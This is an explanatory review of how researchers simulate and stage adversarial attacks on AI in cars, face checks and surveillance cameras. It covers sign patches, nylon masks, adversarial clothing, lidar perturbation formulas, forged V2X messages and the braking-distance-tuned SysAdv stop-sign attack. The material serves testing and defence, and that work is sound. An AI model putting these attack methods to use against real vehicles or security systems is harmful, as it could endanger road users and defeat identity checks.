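# Testing AI in cars, biometrics and surveillance with simulated cyber-physical attacks

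## What is a simulated cyber-physical attack?

A cyber-physical attack targets a system that senses or acts in the physical world. The attacker acts on the system's surroundings, sensors or data links, or on several of these together. In a simulated attack, testers take the attacker's role to learn how the system responds before a real attack happens. Such tests often target surveillance cameras, identity checks and cars with automated driving functions, because these rely on AI models to interpret sensor data.

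*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four commercial car models from best-selling US brands would still recognise stop signs and 25 mph signs with adversarial patches stuck on them. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err. The methods came from earlier academic work, which had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against research models. On the commercial cars, the overall success rate was 6.67%, and 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, method and car never worked. Newer patterns can do much better at the opposite task, making a car recognise a false sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), commercial cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing warning in 97% of runs,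 with ten drives past the sign in each scenario.

A presentation attack shows a sensor a fake, such as a mask worn to fool a face check. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) bought 28 stretchy masks, each printed with a face, from a seller on the craft site Etsy. Twenty-five volunteers and three mannequins wore them in front of an iPhone, and the researchers ran the pictures through five programs designed to tell live faces from fakes. None of the programs had been trained on nylon masks. The researchers set each program to err equally often on masks and on genuine users. When volunteers wore the masks over their faces, error rates ranged from about 2% for the best program to about 17% for the worst.

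In surveillance, Xu, Zhang and colleagues computed a T-shirt pattern to hide the wearer from a person detector called YOLOv2 (*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, 2019). The pattern worked in 74% of video frames when the researchers pasted it into the footage digitally and in 57% when someone wore the shirt. Such clothing has since improved, and in *AdvTiles* (2026) the success rate of real garments was above 90% at most viewing angles.

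### The vocabulary of an attack test

An AI component is a trained model that turns sensor data into a judgement such as "stop sign", "live face" or "person". It is one part of a larger system. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the sequence in a car: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings, software synchronises and merges the recordings, models detect and classify objects, and planning and control software acts on the result. An early error can affect every later step. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) notes that perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight.

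An error in one AI model also doesn't always affect the whole system, so testers need to state where they measured success. Component-level results measure one AI model's errors, while system-level results measure what the whole system does, such as whether the car runs the stop sign, the impostor gets in or the alarm fails to sound. The T-shirt and mask figures are component-level results. A camera may detect the T-shirt's wearer in the next frame, and a nylon mask that passes for a live face still has to match the account holder's face. Wang and colleagues came closer to a system-level result because they judged success by what the finished product showed the driver.

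Attackers can enter the chain at several points. Some attacks don't touch the electronics. Gupta and Passerone recount an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the sign reader returned 80. Others go through data links. An attacker might forge a V2X message (radio traffic between vehicles, or between vehicles and roadside equipment) or carry out an injection attack, which feeds fake video into a face check at a point behind the camera. Researchers use the term "cyber-physical attack" loosely. In *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*, Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) count camera spoofing, lidar saturation, satellite-navigation jamming and computed image patterns as cyber-physical attacks, but a few paragraphs later they list "perception attacks" and "cyber-physical threats" as separate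 items. The broad sense is more practical because a phantom obstacle is equally dangerous whether it enters through the camera lens or a data cable.

A success rate means little without its threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. In a white-box test, the attacker can see inside the AI model, calculate how each change to a pattern shifts the model's output, and adjust the pattern until the model errs. In a black-box test, the attacker can't see inside the target model, so they usually compute the pattern on a model they can open, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. If it does, the attack transfers. Wang and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker because manufacturers keep their sign-reading software closed and nobody has a general method for reverse-engineering it. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in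 *AD²*, assumed a more restricted attacker who can't even send trial inputs to the target.

The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% in the sign tests is a fall in transfer. The earlier researchers had also attacked models they had not used to design the patterns, but these were all research models, and success against them was a poor guide to success against a product.

### From altered files to the test track

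A computed attack exists only in software, while a staged attack involves real objects, people or signals and real hardware. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a digital attack as staying virtual throughout and a physical one as going from virtual to real and back, because someone prints the pattern and a camera then turns it into pixels again. Each conversion loses information. Several set-ups fall between a doctored file and a doctored road sign, and engineers usually order them by increasing realism.

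| Test | What is real | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Altering recorded data | The recording and the AI model | Printing, and the camera's view of the printed object; any effect of the system's own reaction |
| Rendering an object in a virtual scene | The AI model | Real light, real materials and the flaws of real sensors |
| Software in the loop | The system's software, on an ordinary computer | Real sensors, real motion and the product's own computer |
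| Hardware in the loop | The software and the computer it runs on | Real sensor signals and real motion |
| Vehicle in the loop | Software, computer and a moving vehicle | Some or all of the surroundings, and usually real sensor signals |
| Staging the attack in a laboratory or on a track | The object, the sensor and the system under test | Public traffic, and most of the weather, light and distances of ordinary use |

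The "loop" in these names is the circuit from sensing to action and back. The European Union defined both kinds of testing in its 2022 approval rules for automated driving systems, and the European Commission has since amended several of the definitions in those rules. In closed-loop testing, the virtual environment takes the system's actions into account. In open-loop testing, the recorded traffic carries on as before even if the software brakes.

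The difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests is large for attacks. A missed frame in a recording doesn't change the frames after it, but in a closed loop the error moves the car, the next picture comes from the wrong place, and the mistakes may pile up or correct themselves. Sahu and colleagues ran two driving programs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, which advanced a twentieth of a second at a time and paused until the program had sent its commands. They disturbed only the camera images. The driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and ignored signals, fell by up to 99%, and intermittent disturbance was enough to cause catastrophic failures. An open-loop test could have counted the corrupted frames but could not have shown whether they would lead to a crash.

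Adding hardware subjects the driving software to the limits of a real computer. In *FaultGene* (2026), a workstation running CARLA sends up to six camera streams, each at ten pictures a second, over a cable to a small NVIDIA computer of the kind that developers build into robots. The driving software on that computer returns commands a hundred times a second. The researchers were looking for faults, not attacks, but an attack test needs the same wiring. They call their set-up hardware-in-the-loop testing, but it runs a research program on a general-purpose board and so does not meet the EU definition, which requires the final hardware of a specific vehicle sub-system running the final software.

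The names for types of simulated test are often imprecise. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulation and reality differ. They argue that the "in-the-loop" names do not specify which parts of a test are simulated, and propose asking about six parts separately: the road scene, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's own position, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its driving software.

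An experiment with a small model car shows why the separate questions matter. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares matching indoor driving tests run in four ways: entirely in software, with the vehicle in the loop, in mixed reality, and in the real world. With the vehicle in the loop, motion-capture cameras measured the real car's position a hundred times a second and sent it to the simulator. The simulator drew what the car's camera would record from that position, and the driving software used that image to drive the real car. In mixed reality, the software received the real camera picture with only the obstacle drawn in.

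Software-only tests understated how much real runs vary. Using the real vehicle made the motion realistic but left the images artificial, and the artificial images changed the car's behaviour more than the artificial motion had. Of the three partly or wholly virtual methods, only mixed reality reproduced the failures of the real runs. The experiment used a toy-sized car in two rooms, and according to the 2026 review, results on such platforms do not automatically carry over to full-size vehicles. Still, the finding is a concern for attack testing, since most attacks enter through the sensors. A tester would learn less about a printed sticker from a real car on a real track that receives rendered images than from a phone photograph of the sticker. The ladder ranks tests by how much of the system is real, but a high-ranked test may lack the real component that matters for a given attack, while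 a lower-ranked test includes it.

Some teams now try to cover several levels of testing with one tool. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for testing attacks in CARLA, then on hardware and then on real vehicles. The platform supports commercial cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed, but the short paper gives no success rates for them. Other frameworks run only in simulation but cover a wider range of attacks. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, includes forged V2X messages and false satellite positions.

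### Why testers simulate, and what they mean by it

Sahu and colleagues used only a simulator because covering the same variety of scenarios with a real vehicle would have been expensive and demanding. Road tests also expose other people to the failures they are meant to find. According to the 2026 review, testers would need to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that an automated car kills no more people per kilometre than human drivers do, and each change to the software can require new evidence. Defacing a stop sign on a public road or jamming satellite navigation is also an offence in many countries, whatever the motive.

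Simulated tests are also repeatable. A tester can run the same junction in the same light with and without the pattern and usually attribute the difference to the attack, though some simulators give different results on identical runs. However, the simulator may be wrong in either direction. If it is less demanding than reality, real failures never show up, which creates what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. If it is more demanding, it produces false alarms, and engineers spend their time on defects that exist only in the simulator.

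How much these reasons matter depends on the sector, and so does the meaning of "simulate". Sahu and colleagues simulate a sound-wave attack on a camera's image stabiliser by blurring the pictures in software. When Manasa and colleagues write that "it is important to simulate presentation attacks", they mean having people and mannequins wear masks. Both usages make sense. A failed car test can kill someone, and the outcome depends on seconds of continuous motion, so most of the work is done by computer. An attempt to fool a face check takes a second or two, needs a cheap prop and hurts nobody. Its success also depends heavily on how fabric stretches over a head, which is hard to compute but easy to try, so biometric testers mostly stage their attacks physically.

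Surveillance falls between the two, as its researchers tend to simulate an attack first and then test it physically. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated patterned clothes on walking bodies, with moving cloth and changing light, then printed the garments and filmed them. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) used a 3D simulation, followed by tests on groups of volunteers, who were filmed from every side at 2 to 15 metres with a phone and a thermal camera at the same time.

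The later stages of testing are also different for surveillance cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) propose five stages: digital tests on single frames; laboratory tests with a printed or wearable pattern; tests at different distances and with different cameras; tests of whether the attack keeps working over time against software that tracks a person from frame to frame; and tests against visible and thermal cameras together. The fourth stage matters because hiding a person in one frame achieves little if the tracker picks them up again a moment later. They find that most published work covers the early stages and far less covers all five.

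### Who runs the tests: the example of GuardAI

University laboratories ran nearly all the attack tests described so far. Car makers run their own simulations for approval, and under the EU rules the approval authority may check a manufacturer's simulation tools with physical tests. Public research projects, such as GuardAI, bring some of these groups together. GuardAI, which the European Union funds from October 2024 to September 2027, covers vehicles, surveillance and 5G networks. It studies "edge AI", meaning models that run on the device instead of in a distant data centre. Researchers from Cyprus, Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom take part. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, GuardAI is to develop standard evaluation criteria that could lead to certification.

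Surveillance here means drones that watch urban areas for threats. In their plan, Savva and colleagues use "simulated" for both staged and computed attacks. Testers will place physical objects in the scene, tamper with the images and jam the drones' radio links. They will measure the time from detecting an attack to countering it, the share of attacks the defences stop, and the rates of false alarms and misses. For vehicles, the project combines a simulator that can model several kinds of attack with real test vehicles. One is a Polaris Ranger, an electric off-road vehicle fitted with sensors and an on-board AI computer. The team also gave a live public demonstration of a patch working against a person detector at European Researchers' Night in 2025.

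An early GuardAI result uses the word "adversarial" broadly enough to include random noise. The team tested how this noise affected vehicle detection from an ordinary drone camera, alone and paired with an infrared camera. Mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell from 39.87% to 16.23% for the ordinary camera and from 53.31% to 20.89% for the pair. The pair scored higher both with and without noise, but it lost more points. Random noise imitates a failing sensor rather than a deliberate attempt to fool the detector. A pattern computed to fool both cameras at once, like the one on the visible-thermal clothing, is a different and probably harder test.

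## How is an attack on a car built in a simulator?

To attack a connected car in software, testers have to model what its sensors record, how the surrounding traffic moves and which radio messages arrive. They often link separate simulators, one for each job. Christos Anagnostopoulos and four colleagues in Greece built one of these linked systems with GuardAI funding. Their paper, *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, has enough detail to follow an attack from the set-up file to the final score.

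### Three simulators on one clock

CARLA draws the streets and computes what a car's cameras, radar and lidar would record there. SUMO, a traffic simulator, moves the vehicles along their routes. Artery simulates the V2X radio messages according to European standards. *OpenCAMS* (2025) divides the work similarly. In its example of a platoon, a line of cars that coordinate by radio, CARLA handles each car's sensors and decisions, SUMO moves the traffic around them, and OMNeT++, the network simulator that Artery also uses, carries the messages.

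In the Greek framework, the tester writes a single configuration file. It sets the run's length and time step, the weather and sensors for CARLA, the routes and driving behaviour for SUMO, the radio power for Artery, and the attack. The framework reads the file and starts all three simulators.

The simulators must then agree on the time and on where every vehicle is. Artery keeps the clock. The tester chooses whether SUMO or CARLA controls the vehicles, and the other program copies their movements. Each time step runs as follows:

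1. Artery moves the clock forward by one step and makes SUMO do the same.
2. The framework reads the vehicles' new positions from the program that controls them and copies them into the other one.
3. Artery updates its own record of the vehicles and sends out their cooperative awareness messages (CAMs), the routine broadcasts in which cars report their position, speed and heading.
4. The framework saves the sensor data and messages, or passes them to driving software through ROS 2, a widely used set of tools for connecting the programs in a robot.

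Without the shared clock, a car might brake in CARLA while Artery was still broadcasting the car's old speed. If another car then reacted badly, the tester couldn't tell whether the attack or the simulator had caused it.

### Moving, removing and adding lidar points

A lidar scan reaches the car's software as a point cloud, a set of 3D points that mark where laser pulses hit something. A detector then draws a box around each object it recognises. The framework alters the cloud after CARLA produces it and before the detector receives it. All three of its lidar attacks are white-box because they use the detector's gradient, which shows how the detector's error would change if a point moved slightly.

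The first attack moves existing points. Call the original cloud P and the altered cloud P′, and let δᵢ be the displacement of point i. G is the set of correct boxes, which the simulator can supply exactly because it placed the vehicles. D(P′, G) is the detection loss, a number that grows as the detector's output departs from G. The attack looks for displacements that make the following total as small as possible:

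L = −D(P′, G) + λ · Σ‖δᵢ‖²

Here ‖δᵢ‖ is the distance point i has moved, and Σ adds the squares of these distances over all points. The first term falls as the detector's errors grow, and the second falls as the points move back toward their original positions. The tester sets the weight λ to control how heavily movement counts against the attack.

To reduce L, the framework uses projected gradient descent, a standard method for computing attacks. It starts by shifting every point slightly at random, then repeats this update:

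P′ ← clip(P′ − α · g / ‖g‖)

The gradient g gives the direction in which L rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers L. Dividing g by its length, ‖g‖, keeps only the direction, and α sets the size of the step. The "clip" operation is the projection that gives the method its name. If a point is further than a limit ε from its original position, clip moves it back along a straight line until it is exactly ε away. The researchers tried limits from 0.5 cm to 10 cm, with 40 updates each time and α set to one thirtieth of ε.

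The second attack removes points. It gives each point a saliency score, which is the length of the gradient of D with respect to that point's position. A high score means a tiny shift of the point would change the detector's error a lot. The attack deletes the highest-scoring points over ten rounds and recalculates the scores as it goes.

The third attack adds 300 points. They start at the positions of the highest-scoring existing points, and gradient descent then shifts them within a set limit while the original points stay where they are. To keep the new cloud similar to the old one, the attack also penalises the Chamfer distance between them:

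C(P, P′) = mean of d(p, P′)² over all p in P + mean of d(q, P)² over all q in P′

In this formula, p is a point of the original cloud P, and d(p, P′) is its distance to the nearest point of the altered cloud P′. q is a point of the altered cloud, and d(q, P) is its distance to the nearest point of the original cloud. Two identical clouds have a Chamfer distance of zero. The researchers also report this distance for all three attacks as a measure of how noticeable the changes are.

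### What an accuracy ratio of 73.20% means

For the demonstration, the researchers recorded five minutes of simulated driving in one CARLA town, which gave 3,000 scans from a 64-channel lidar. They attacked SECOND, a published lidar detector, and scored it by mean average precision. This score falls when the detector misses objects, misplaces their boxes or reports objects that aren't there. The accuracy ratio is the score on attacked scans divided by the score on clean ones.

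The paper reports ratios but not the clean score used to calculate them. Four of the five researchers later tested SECOND on KITTI, a collection of real urban recordings, and it scored 70.43 out of 100 before any attack (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*). The table uses 70.43 as an assumed clean score for the simulated drive.

| Attack | Setting | Accuracy ratio | Score if the clean score were 70.43 | Chamfer distance |
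|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving points | Up to 10 cm | 73.20% | 51.6 | 0.01533 |
| Removing points | 1% of the cloud | 91.77% | 64.6 | 0.07035 |
| Adding points | 300 points, shifted up to 50 cm | 78.46% | 55.3 | 0.00126 |

Under that assumption, moving the points lowers the detector's score by about 19 points. False alarms and badly placed boxes also lower the score, so the 27% drop doesn't mean that the detector misses 27% of the cars. The same ratio would reduce a weaker detector's clean score of 40 to 29.3, a loss of less than 11 points. Ratios are good for comparing attacks on one detector, but they don't show how well the detector worked before the attack.

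Smaller changes did less damage. SECOND kept 98.77% of its accuracy when points moved by up to 1 cm and 89.07% when they moved by up to 5 cm. When points were added, raising the distance limit from 50 cm to a metre had little further effect, reducing the accuracy kept from 78.46% to 77.09%.

The researchers concluded that altering the existing geometry harms the detector more than adding points does. But the two attacks differ greatly in scale. If the distances are in metres, a Chamfer distance of 0.01533 requires the points to have moved almost 9 cm on average (root mean square). So the attack that altered the geometry shifted much of the scan by close to the maximum, while the other added only 300 points. The published results also don't include a test with random movements of the same size, which would show how much of the damage came from the computed pattern and how much from blurring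 the whole scene.

The Chamfer distance is also a doubtful measure of how noticeable an attack is. Adding points scores very low because the formula averages over the whole cloud, which 300 extra points barely change. Removing 1% of the points scores highest, although it did the least damage. That score implies that the removed points lay about 2.7 metres (again as a root mean square) from their nearest surviving neighbour, so the attack must have cleared whole patches or removed isolated points. In one scan the researchers show, it erased an object so completely that the detector missed it, which is surprising given the ratio of 91.77%.

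### What the lidar demonstration leaves out

All three attacks edit the sensor data directly. The researchers did not model a laser, reflective object or other device that could cause the changes, and real lidar hardware limits what such a device could do. The attack also uses the correct boxes and can compute 40 updates for each scan before the detector receives it. A real attacker would have to deliver the change while the lidar was scanning ten times a second.

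The demonstration is also an open-loop test at component level. The framework can feed live data to driving software, but the researchers only scored a detector on recorded scans. They did not test whether a lost detection box would make a car brake late or drive differently. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examines this by attacking three complete driving programs in CARLA.

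Results for a single detector can also mislead. Gkillas and colleagues repeated the simulated tests and added another detector, PointPillars. When the attack moved points by up to 10 cm, SECOND again kept about 73% of its accuracy, but PointPillars kept only 3.46%. When the attack added points instead, PointPillars kept 93.90% and SECOND 78.46%, so testing only one attack could make either detector look safer.

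The simulated scans made both detectors look more robust than they were in the same tests on real scans from KITTI. With 1.5% of the points removed, SECOND kept 85.32% of its accuracy on the CARLA scans but only 67.98% on the KITTI scans, while PointPillars kept 80.02% and 57.40%. The scenes also differed, so the sensor model may not be the only cause of the gap. The simulated figure also varies between papers, since the earlier one gives 88.75% for SECOND at the same setting.

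Gkillas and colleagues describe white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk, but one of their results contradicts this. They attacked LENet, a model that labels every part of a lidar scan as road, car, person and so on. Projected gradient descent, with full access to the gradient, cut its score from 64.7 to 38.3. A black-box method that could only submit altered scans and read the output cut it to 19.5 under the same limit on the size of the changes. Part of the reason may be the step size, which was so small that a value could only reach the limit if all 40 updates pushed it the same way. A result from projected gradient descent is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the damage an attacker could do, since a better search may find more.

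LiDAR-SHIELD makes it easier to run several attacks on several models. The tested model stays on its own software and returns a description of itself, its output for a given scan, or its gradient when requested over a web connection. Testers can connect a new model by writing one short loading function instead of rebuilding each attack for it.

### False messages and false positions

The communication attacks in the Greek framework need no gradient. In the simplest, the attacker broadcasts CAMs with a false position or speed. In a Sybil attack, one attacker pretends to be many vehicles. The framework simulates this by creating several ghost senders in Artery, each broadcasting its own false position.

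Digital signatures can prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but an authorised sender can still send false information. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a Sybil attacker may also clone valid credentials, or exploit the delay before other cars are notified that a credential has been cancelled. In a replay attack, the attacker resends a message that was true when it was first sent. An old emergency-braking warning, resent at another time or place, can make cars brake when there is no hazard.

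The framework also simulates two attacks on satellite positioning. The random bias attack replaces a vehicle's true position x with x + δ, where each coordinate of δ is a random number between −Δ and Δ. The tester sets Δ to the largest error that seems plausible. The position-altering attack moves the reported position much farther than a normal error would. A real spoofer would transmit counterfeit satellite signals, from which the car's receiver would calculate the wrong position. The framework instead writes the false position directly into the data, so testers can see how driving software handles a false position but not how hard it would be for a spoofer to produce one.

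The paper reports no results for any of these attacks. The same five researchers presented a further simulation platform in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) and used it to show how spoofed positions affect remote driving and the methods cars use to locate themselves together.

Gaber and colleagues tested false messages on a larger scale. They linked SUMO to a different network simulator and wrote 76 attacks in nine groups. Each run simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, 374 of them attackers. Another 150 vehicles adjusted their speed in response to incoming messages, which made the test closed-loop.

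With no attack, the traffic had 66 collisions. Attacks on reported speed and motion raised the total to 105. The total was 74 with false positions or missing messages, and 76 with false identities. It fell to 60 when the attackers targeted emergency-braking and intersection warnings, but Gaber and colleagues warn against reading a lower total as an improvement. They used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so nobody knows how much the totals would vary by chance, and differences of eight or ten collisions may mean little. The rise to 105 is harder to dismiss as chance, but only 17 of those collisions involved a car that was acting on a false message at that moment.

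The individual records are more convincing than the totals. In one, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second, about 166 km/h. The car behind it, which was almost at a standstill, accelerated in response and hit it two seconds later at about 24 km/h. In another, a stationary attacker claimed to be accelerating, and a second car began to move. The second car accurately broadcast its own movement, and a third car set off in response. An open-loop test on recorded messages would miss this chain of reactions.

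However, the set-up favoured the attackers. The researchers switched off message security and disabled SUMO's own check for a safe following speed whenever a car was acting on radio messages. The programs controlling the reacting cars used only these messages, with no camera or lidar to detect a stationary car ahead. The collisions therefore show what can happen to a car that relies entirely on radio messages, and a car that also checks its own sensors would probably do better.

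### Platforms that add real cars or hostile drivers

MetAdv, the CARLA-based platform from Liu and colleagues, has three layers. The top layer holds the attacks and the controls for a test, the middle layer runs the simulated scene, and the bottom layer sends the simulator's control commands to physical vehicles. MetAdv offers 23 digital attacks, including projected gradient descent, and ten physical ones. "Physical" describes what the attack depicts, such as camouflage on the body of a car. Camouflage rendered in CARLA is still a computed attack, and rendering it does not show whether the pattern would survive printing.

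Computing camouflage with projected gradient descent requires knowing how each change to the pattern would alter the final picture. An ordinary game-style renderer like CARLA's doesn't provide this, so Liu and colleagues draw the camouflage with a second renderer that does, and use CARLA for the background.

MetAdv can also make the surrounding traffic dangerous. A language model picks a vehicle whose behaviour could endanger the tested car, and other vehicles then take risky paths that make a collision more likely. A person can sit in a driving simulator or a real car during the test while the platform records their brain activity and eye movements. It also logs each time they take over the controls, which gives a rough measure of how well the driving software performs. MetAdv has no published success rates, so it shows what testers could try but not how any car would perform. *VP-AutoTest*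 (2025) likewise combines virtual and physical testing, and its surrounding vehicles adapt to the tested car's behaviour as it drives.

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, do report results for hostile drivers. Their platform replays real traffic from Waymo's public data and uses an image generator to turn each moment into realistic camera pictures. The tested program drives through the scene once while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. For the second run, a traffic-prediction model proposes 32 paths for one of those vehicles, and the platform picks the path with the highest score:

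Score = p · cᵃ · e^(−bJ)

Here p is the model's estimate of how likely a driver is to take the path, and c is higher the sooner the path would hit the course the tested car took in the first run. J measures how jerky the movement is, and the weights a and b set how much collisions and jerkiness count. The formula favours paths that lead to an early crash but still look like something a driver might do.

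Geng and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two programs that turn camera pictures directly into a driving path, on 500 traffic segments. UniAD completed 86.7% of the segments in ordinary traffic and 39.8% with a hostile vehicle, while VAD completed 80.6% and 40.8%. Both conditions used generated pictures, so poor pictures alone can't explain the drop. They may have made the drop larger, because UniAD's score for detecting objects was 37.93 on real photographs and 18.46 on generated ones. The programs received new pictures only twice a second, which is slow for an emergency. The comparison included no human or other reference driver, so it is unclear how many of the crashes were avoidable.

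## When does fooling a car's detector change what the car does?

A car approaching a stop sign records dozens of pictures of it but only has to recognise it in a few, as long as the car still has room to brake. Early research on stop-sign attacks ignored this and treated an attack as a danger to traffic if the detector missed the sign in a high share of video frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to check whether the leading attacks would make a car run the sign, and none did in its simulated drives. All five researchers on the study later took part in the tests on commercial cars described at the start.

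### Real footage and a simulated drive

The 2023 study combined a physical attack with a simulated one. The researchers printed full-size stop signs using patterns from three published methods for hiding the signs from detectors, known as RP2, SIB and FTE. They stood each sign at the roadside and filmed it with a phone along the path a car would drive, from 45 metres away down to 4. Earlier tests had moved the camera straight towards the sign, which is not how a car approaches one.

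They then divided the approach into nine distance bands, most of them 5 metres long, and ran object detectors on at least 400 frames from each to measure its detection rate. In the simulator, the program already had the sign's position. It randomly passed the sign to the driving software or withheld it, based on the detection rate for the car's current distance. The simulated pictures didn't have to look real because the errors came from real footage.

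The rest of the car was software. A tracker linked detections of the same object across frames, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system chose the path, and a controller from the open-source program OpenPilot set the speed. The car drove in a closed loop at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

The attacks hid the sign in between 5.2% and 71.2% of frames, depending on the pattern and the detector, but the car never crossed the stop line.

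The 71.2% is also less impressive than it sounds. The table shows how often two of the detectors found an ordinary sign and how often they found an attacked one.

| Distance | YOLOv2, ordinary sign | YOLOv2, RP2 pattern | YOLOv3, ordinary sign | YOLOv3, SIB pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 93.7% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
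| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% |

The 71.2% is RP2's success rate against YOLOv2, taken as a plain average over all nine distance bands. Five of those bands are beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 couldn't detect an ordinary stop sign either, so the attack's success rate there would be practically 100% even if it had no effect. An ordinary sign scored the same way would have an "attack success rate" of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

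### One approach at 30 mph

The car still stopped when the SIB pattern was used against YOLOv3 because the detector kept finding the sign while there was room to brake. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car braking hard at 6 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres to stop, so 15 to 20 metres is the last distance band in which it can detect the sign and still stop in time. In that band, the detector found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames.

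Suppose the camera delivers ten frames a second and each frame is an independent draw. The car crosses the band in 0.37 seconds, which is three or four frames. The chance that all four miss the sign is

0.096⁴ ≈ 0.000085,

or about one in 12,000. With three frames it is about one in 1,100.

The attacker doesn't need the detector to miss every frame, because trackers don't act on a single detection. With Apollo's settings, a tracker accepts an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. The chance of four straight detections at 90.4% is only 67%, so at ten frames a second, about a third of approaches would reach the 15-metre mark without a new track from this band alone. A higher frame rate makes the attack harder. At 20 frames a second, the band holds seven or eight frames, and the chance of four detections in a row somewhere among them rises to between 86%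 and 92%.

The weakest assumption here is that detection in one frame is independent of detection in the next. The simulation also made this assumption, because it dropped detections at random. On a real road, the angle or glare that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where all four frames succeed or fail together, the chance of missing the sign in all four is 9.6% instead of one in 12,000. A real car could therefore miss more signs than the hybrid method predicts, even with the same detection rates.

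### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues concluded that earlier attackers had optimised for the wrong objective, not that stop-sign attacks are harmless. They built a better attack called SysAdv, which can be added to existing methods.

The first change concerns the size of the sign in the picture. A method that computes a pattern tries it at many sizes so that it works at many distances, and earlier methods gave every size equal weight. A car at constant speed doesn't see the sizes equally often. For a sign of width L at distance D, seen through a lens of focal length f, the width in the picture is

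s = f · L / D.

The sign looks small for most of the approach and then grows quickly at the end. The number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s², so SysAdv weights each size by 1/s².

The other change in SysAdv concentrates the pattern's effect on a middle range of distances, which the researchers call the system-critical range. Closer than that, the car is within its braking distance and can no longer stop at the line, so hiding the sign achieves nothing. Much farther away, the detector misses an ordinary sign too.

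| Pattern and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rises from zero to about 72%, which the researchers report as an increase of "around 70%". The size weighting alone gives 20% and the distance limits alone 28%, so most of the gain comes from combining them. Over all distances, the share of missed frames rose only from 55% to 74% on average, but within the critical range it more than doubled, from 31% to 69%. A tester who looked only at the overall rate would have seen a moderate improvement and missed that the attack had gone from useless to dangerous.

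The slowest car, at 25 mph, was the hardest to fool because it can brake later, so the pattern has to work at close range, where the sign fills more of the picture. The 10% for YOLOv5 required an additional adjustment to the pattern, and without that adjustment the car always stopped.

The table leaves out speeds at which the car didn't reliably stop for an ordinary sign. This seems inconsistent with the study's earlier results, in which the car stopped for ordinary signs at all three speeds with every detector.

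The finding of zero violations also depends on how hard the car brakes. The researchers reran the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two strengths of braking. With hard braking there were still no violations. With gentle braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, the car ran the sign in up to half of the trials. A gently braking car needs about 36 metres to stop from that speed, and at 35 to 40 metres YOLOv5 detected even an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames. The researchers give no violation rate for an ordinary sign at this setting, so the detector's limited range, rather than the attack, may have caused some of the violations.

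For pedestrians, the researchers pasted the 2019 T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues into real footage and fed the detection rates into the same simulated car. The original pattern led the car to hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. There is again no comparison with ordinary clothes, but the zero found for stop signs still shouldn't be extended to every object a car has to detect.

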